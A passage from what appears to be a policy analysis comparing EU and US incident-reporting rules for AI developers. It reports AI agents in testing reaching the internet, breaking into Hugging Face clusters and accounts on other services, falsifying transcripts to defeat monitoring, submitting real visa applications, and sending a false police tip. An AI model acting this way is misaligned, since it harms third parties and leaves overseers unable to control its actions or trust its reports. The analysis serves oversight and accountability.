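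Near misses are another gap. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models in testing were reaching the internet. A second alert followed on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Neither event clearly had to be reported, because no listed harm had occurred. An early report might have prompted questions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to clarify that attacks by a model count as incidents, and to cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. They also propose reporting for purely internal models with a substantial impact in the EU, though they doubt that the current Act supports this. Amended guidelines could help with the first two proposals, but the third would probably need new legislation because guidelines cannot extend the Act to models that Article 2 excludes. As an alternative, they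 suggest shielding companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation law does. This would help most with incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed, which companies otherwise have an incentive to keep quiet about.

### The Commission's requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, its first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had already been in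 close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, models that are hard to monitor, and AI that improves itself.

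Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received formal requests from the AI Office, according to press reports. Both had given the office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission had not received a complete count under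 the reporting duty.

These requests rest on Article 91, and a company can be fined for answering incompletely or misleadingly, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The requests do not mean that the Commission has opened formal proceedings, since its procedural rules (EUR-Lex) allow it to investigate first. The AI Office can also use Article 91 when there has been no serious incident. It can ask OpenAI, as the provider of Sol and other marketed models, for whatever information it needs to assess compliance. The dispute over Article 55 therefore matters most for incidents that the AI Office has not heard of.

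### Who reports under the cyber rules

NIS2 and the GDPR place the reporting duty on the organisation whose services or data an attack affects. Neither requires a developer to report that its model broke into another company's systems.

Hugging Face probably had to report the incident under NIS2. The directive covers cloud providers of at least medium size, and Hugging Face plausibly counts as a cloud provider because it hosts other people's models and applications. A directive binds companies only once national law implements it, and French law would probably apply here because Hugging Face has an office in Paris. If the duty applied, the incident was almost certainly significant. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, significant incidents include suspected malicious access that could severely disrupt a cloud provider's operations, and incidents that could expose trade secrets. The agents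 gained administrator-level access to several production clusters and took private code. If they also took personal data, Hugging Face may have had to notify a data protection authority.

Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, so its early warning to the CSIRT was due by 17 July and its fuller notification by 19 July. OpenAI identified its link to the intrusion only on 20 July, so both reports would have described an AI agent of unknown origin. If Hugging Face sent its notification on the last permitted day, its final report was due by 19 August. That report could have named OpenAI, but OpenAI did not publish its technical findings until a week after that deadline.

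If NIS2 covers OpenAI, the company may have had to report the compromise of its own cluster. However, OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or the availability of its products, and any report would have concerned its own systems rather than Hugging Face's.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began only in September. If the same incident happened today, manufacturers of the software whose flaws the agents exploited might have to report those flaws. But the duty applies to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an AI agent trying to pass a test counts as one.

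Victims also can't report attacks they haven't noticed. While reviewing the intrusion, OpenAI found that its models had used accounts on four other online services, in two cases only to read data. It said it would notify the owners of affected services directly, and some of them may not have known there was anything to report until it did.

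## The US choice between extending cyber reporting and a separate AI duty

No US federal law currently requires AI developers to report incidents. Congress could fill this gap by extending the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require victims of cyberattacks to report them. It could instead create a separate duty for developers, as California and New York have done.

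| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | "Covered entities" in 16 critical infrastructure sectors | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Waiting for a final rule |
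| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

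### What each law covers

Private companies do not yet have to report anything under CIRCIA. In April 2024, CISA proposed the rule that would put the Act into effect, but it missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

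Under the proposed rule, a cyber incident is substantial if it leads to any of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its business or services;
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain.

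The proposal would cover most companies in the 16 sectors that exceed the federal size limits for small businesses, and some smaller ones. Commenters objected that this was too many companies and that the definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA heard more comments at town halls in June. Three lawyers' account of those meetings, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), suggests that the final rule may differ from the proposal.

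California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

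A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For instance, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law, as amended in 2026, largely adopts California's definitions.

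### Federal plans

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies signed its plan for independent audits and internal controls in September 2026, and that the US will keep a self-regulatory framework. In October the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but its statement does not create a legal duty. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

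Several members of Congress want a separate AI duty. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes serious-incident reporting, according to the compliance software company RadarFirst. In November, three other representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes safety frameworks, civil penalties and channels for working with the government. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

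Congress could also remove the state duties. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies. But if Congress overrides the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, developers will have no legal duty to report.

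### The case for extending CIRCIA

Few people have openly proposed adding AI incidents to CIRCIA. The closest position is support for using existing laws and channels. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CISA to add AI to its existing playbooks for cyber incidents. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, the Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a witness, warned that without CIRCIA, private-sector incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way", according to White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. However, Leiserson was asking for the Act's implementation, not for its extension to AI.

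There is still a good case for extending cyber reporting. CISA already has a reporting portal, and its new form covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. A question about AI agents would be a small addition. Under CIRCIA, the government generally cannot use a report to take enforcement action against the company that filed it, and the report is exempt from public-records requests. The sponsors of a new AI law would have to negotiate such protections again.

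Many of this year's most serious AI incidents were also intrusions. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta carried out hacks in the six months before the hearing. The victim of an attack can report it whichever model carried it out. A reporting duty on developers would miss many attacks by criminals who run a freely downloadable model on their own servers, because the developer may never learn of them.

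The promise of one report per event is less convincing. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. Nobody outside government can check how well it fits until CISA publishes the rule.

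CISA's staff are also less of an advantage than they seem. The agency had hundreds of critical vacancies in September, although it was about to fill them (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

The main difficulty with extending cyber reporting is that CIRCIA covers cyber incidents, and CISA cannot extend it by rule to AI failures that do not compromise any computer system. Congress would have to vote to extend it, just as it would to create a separate duty. Extending the Act would also reopen a statute that has gone more than four years without a final rule.

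### The case for a separate duty

At the same hearing, Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Congress to make AI companies "report serious incidents to any relevant federal regulators". The best support for treating these reports separately comes from the government's cyber agencies. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The practices are voluntary. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

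In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computer systems. But an agent can make unauthorised payments or move machinery without breaching any system's security.

Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind in October. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department said its systems were never compromised, so a law about cyber incidents would probably not have required a report.

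The developer may also be the only company that can explain an intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour deadline like CIRCIA's would have expired before OpenAI identified its models' role. The victim could have named OpenAI later in a supplement to its report, but it still would not have had OpenAI's logs or known what instructions the agents had received.

CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident expressly excludes events that imminently, but do not actually, jeopardise a system. The October practices, by contrast, define near misses and set out channels for sharing them with the three agencies. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals one failure. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), count events that "could have caused harm" as incidents. Their framework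 covers safety and rights but not attacks on AI systems by outsiders, and supporters of extension could cite that gap as a reason to keep CIRCIA for such attacks.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a mandatory system for frontier AI, which it classes as "security-critical" along with civil nuclear power and aviation. But the proposed system starts after deployment. A US duty should also apply before release, because both the Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents and the visa applications happened during tests.

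Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the hearing that the hacks "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments and supervised the runs. He would rely on liability and on the commission's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. His argument is a good reason not to treat an AI agent as an excuse, but regulators still need reports because they cannot investigate decisions they have not heard about. Existing criminal law also has a gap, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, Johnson notes, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked the agent to hack anything.

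Burlison also objected that a regulation can take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology may look entirely different. The objection applies more to technical standards than to a duty to describe what happened. But it does apply to SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

The legal risk created by candid reports is a harder problem. A useful report explains what failed and when engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law but does not give developers CIRCIA's protection against enforcement. A federal AI duty could include that protection, but regulators would then have to prove violations with other evidence.

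A deadline also doesn't help if the developer is slow to notice the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. Under a law whose deadline runs from discovery, most of that delay would have been lawful.

### Relief for duplicate reports

Congress could also combine the two routes by creating a separate duty for AI developers and exempting them where another report already contains the same information. Under CIRCIA, for example, a company need not report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. But this exemption takes effect only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing the reports. CIRCIA also requires federal agencies that receive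 cyber incident reports to pass them to CISA within 24 hours.

The EU equivalence rule contains no such conditions, so the operator of the burnt-out substation would be exempt even if the CSIRT never passed the operator's report to the AI authority. Under a US-style rule, the operator would have to report twice until the two authorities had arranged to share reports.

The American version does more to keep the government informed, but companies may wait a long time for relief. Banks, for example, must tell their federal regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours. That rule does not prescribe what the notice must contain, so a brief phone call can satisfy it but would hardly give CISA substantially similar information. The regulators might have to expand the rule before CISA could accept it as a substitute.

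CIRCIA's exemption lets a report to another federal agency replace one to CISA, but not the reverse. A new AI law would therefore need its own exemption for developers that have already reported to CISA. CIRCIA's exemption also does not cover reports to California or New York.

SB 53 has a similar provision for future federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers can then comply with that instead. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could be unaware of incidents, as could an EU market surveillance authority.

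A combined system would work best if it exempted companies only from filing truly duplicate reports. When someone steals a developer's model weights, the developer is also the victim, and one report could serve both CISA and an AI regulator. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the developer and the victim each know things the other does not. Both should report, and the agencies should match the two accounts.

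### Four events under the three sets of rules

The CIRCIA column follows the proposed rule, and the EU column follows the AI Act as it will apply after the postponement of the high-risk rules.

| Event | CIRCIA | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into another company | Yes, from the victim, if it is a covered entity and the incident is substantial | Usually no. Yes, from the developer, if death, injury or catastrophic harm results, or if the model's deception meets the fourth test | Yes, from the victim under NIS2, if it is covered and the incident is significant. Yes, from the developer under the Code of Practice, if it signed the Code and the AI Act covers the model |
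| Outsiders steal model weights | Yes, from the developer, if it is a covered entity | No, unless death, injury or catastrophic harm results; then yes, from the developer | Yes, from the developer under the Code, on the same conditions |
| A bank's model discriminates against loan applicants | No report from anyone | No report from anyone | Yes, from the model's provider, at least if the discrimination is large-scale. A bank that bought the model must alert the provider and the authority |
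| Staff catch a dangerous failure before it does harm | No report from anyone | Usually no. Yes, from the developer, if the model's deception meets the fourth test | No report under the AI Act. Yes, from the operator under NIS2, if the failure compromised its service or data and could have caused severe disruption |

California's SB 53 might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody was hurt, but some of the agents falsified their transcripts during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. If the falsification defeated OpenAI's monitoring and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law about unreleased models. It applies once a developer starts training a frontier model, so it would not matter that the main attacker was an unreleased prototype.

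By contrast, a thief could copy the weights of an entire frontier model without triggering a report under SB 53, which requires one only after someone is injured or a catastrophe occurs. By then the model may have spread too widely for a report to help. CIRCIA would probably cover the theft as a substantial loss of confidentiality if the final rule treats large AI developers as covered entities.

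Neither CIRCIA nor SB 53 would reveal the discriminatory credit model, even if Congress extended CIRCIA to intrusions by AI agents or copied SB 53 at federal level. US lenders must give reasons when they reject an applicant, and federal law prohibits discrimination in lending, but a rejected applicant sees only their own decision. To bring such a model to light, Congress would have to make harm to people's rights reportable, as the EU did in point (c) of its definition of a serious incident.
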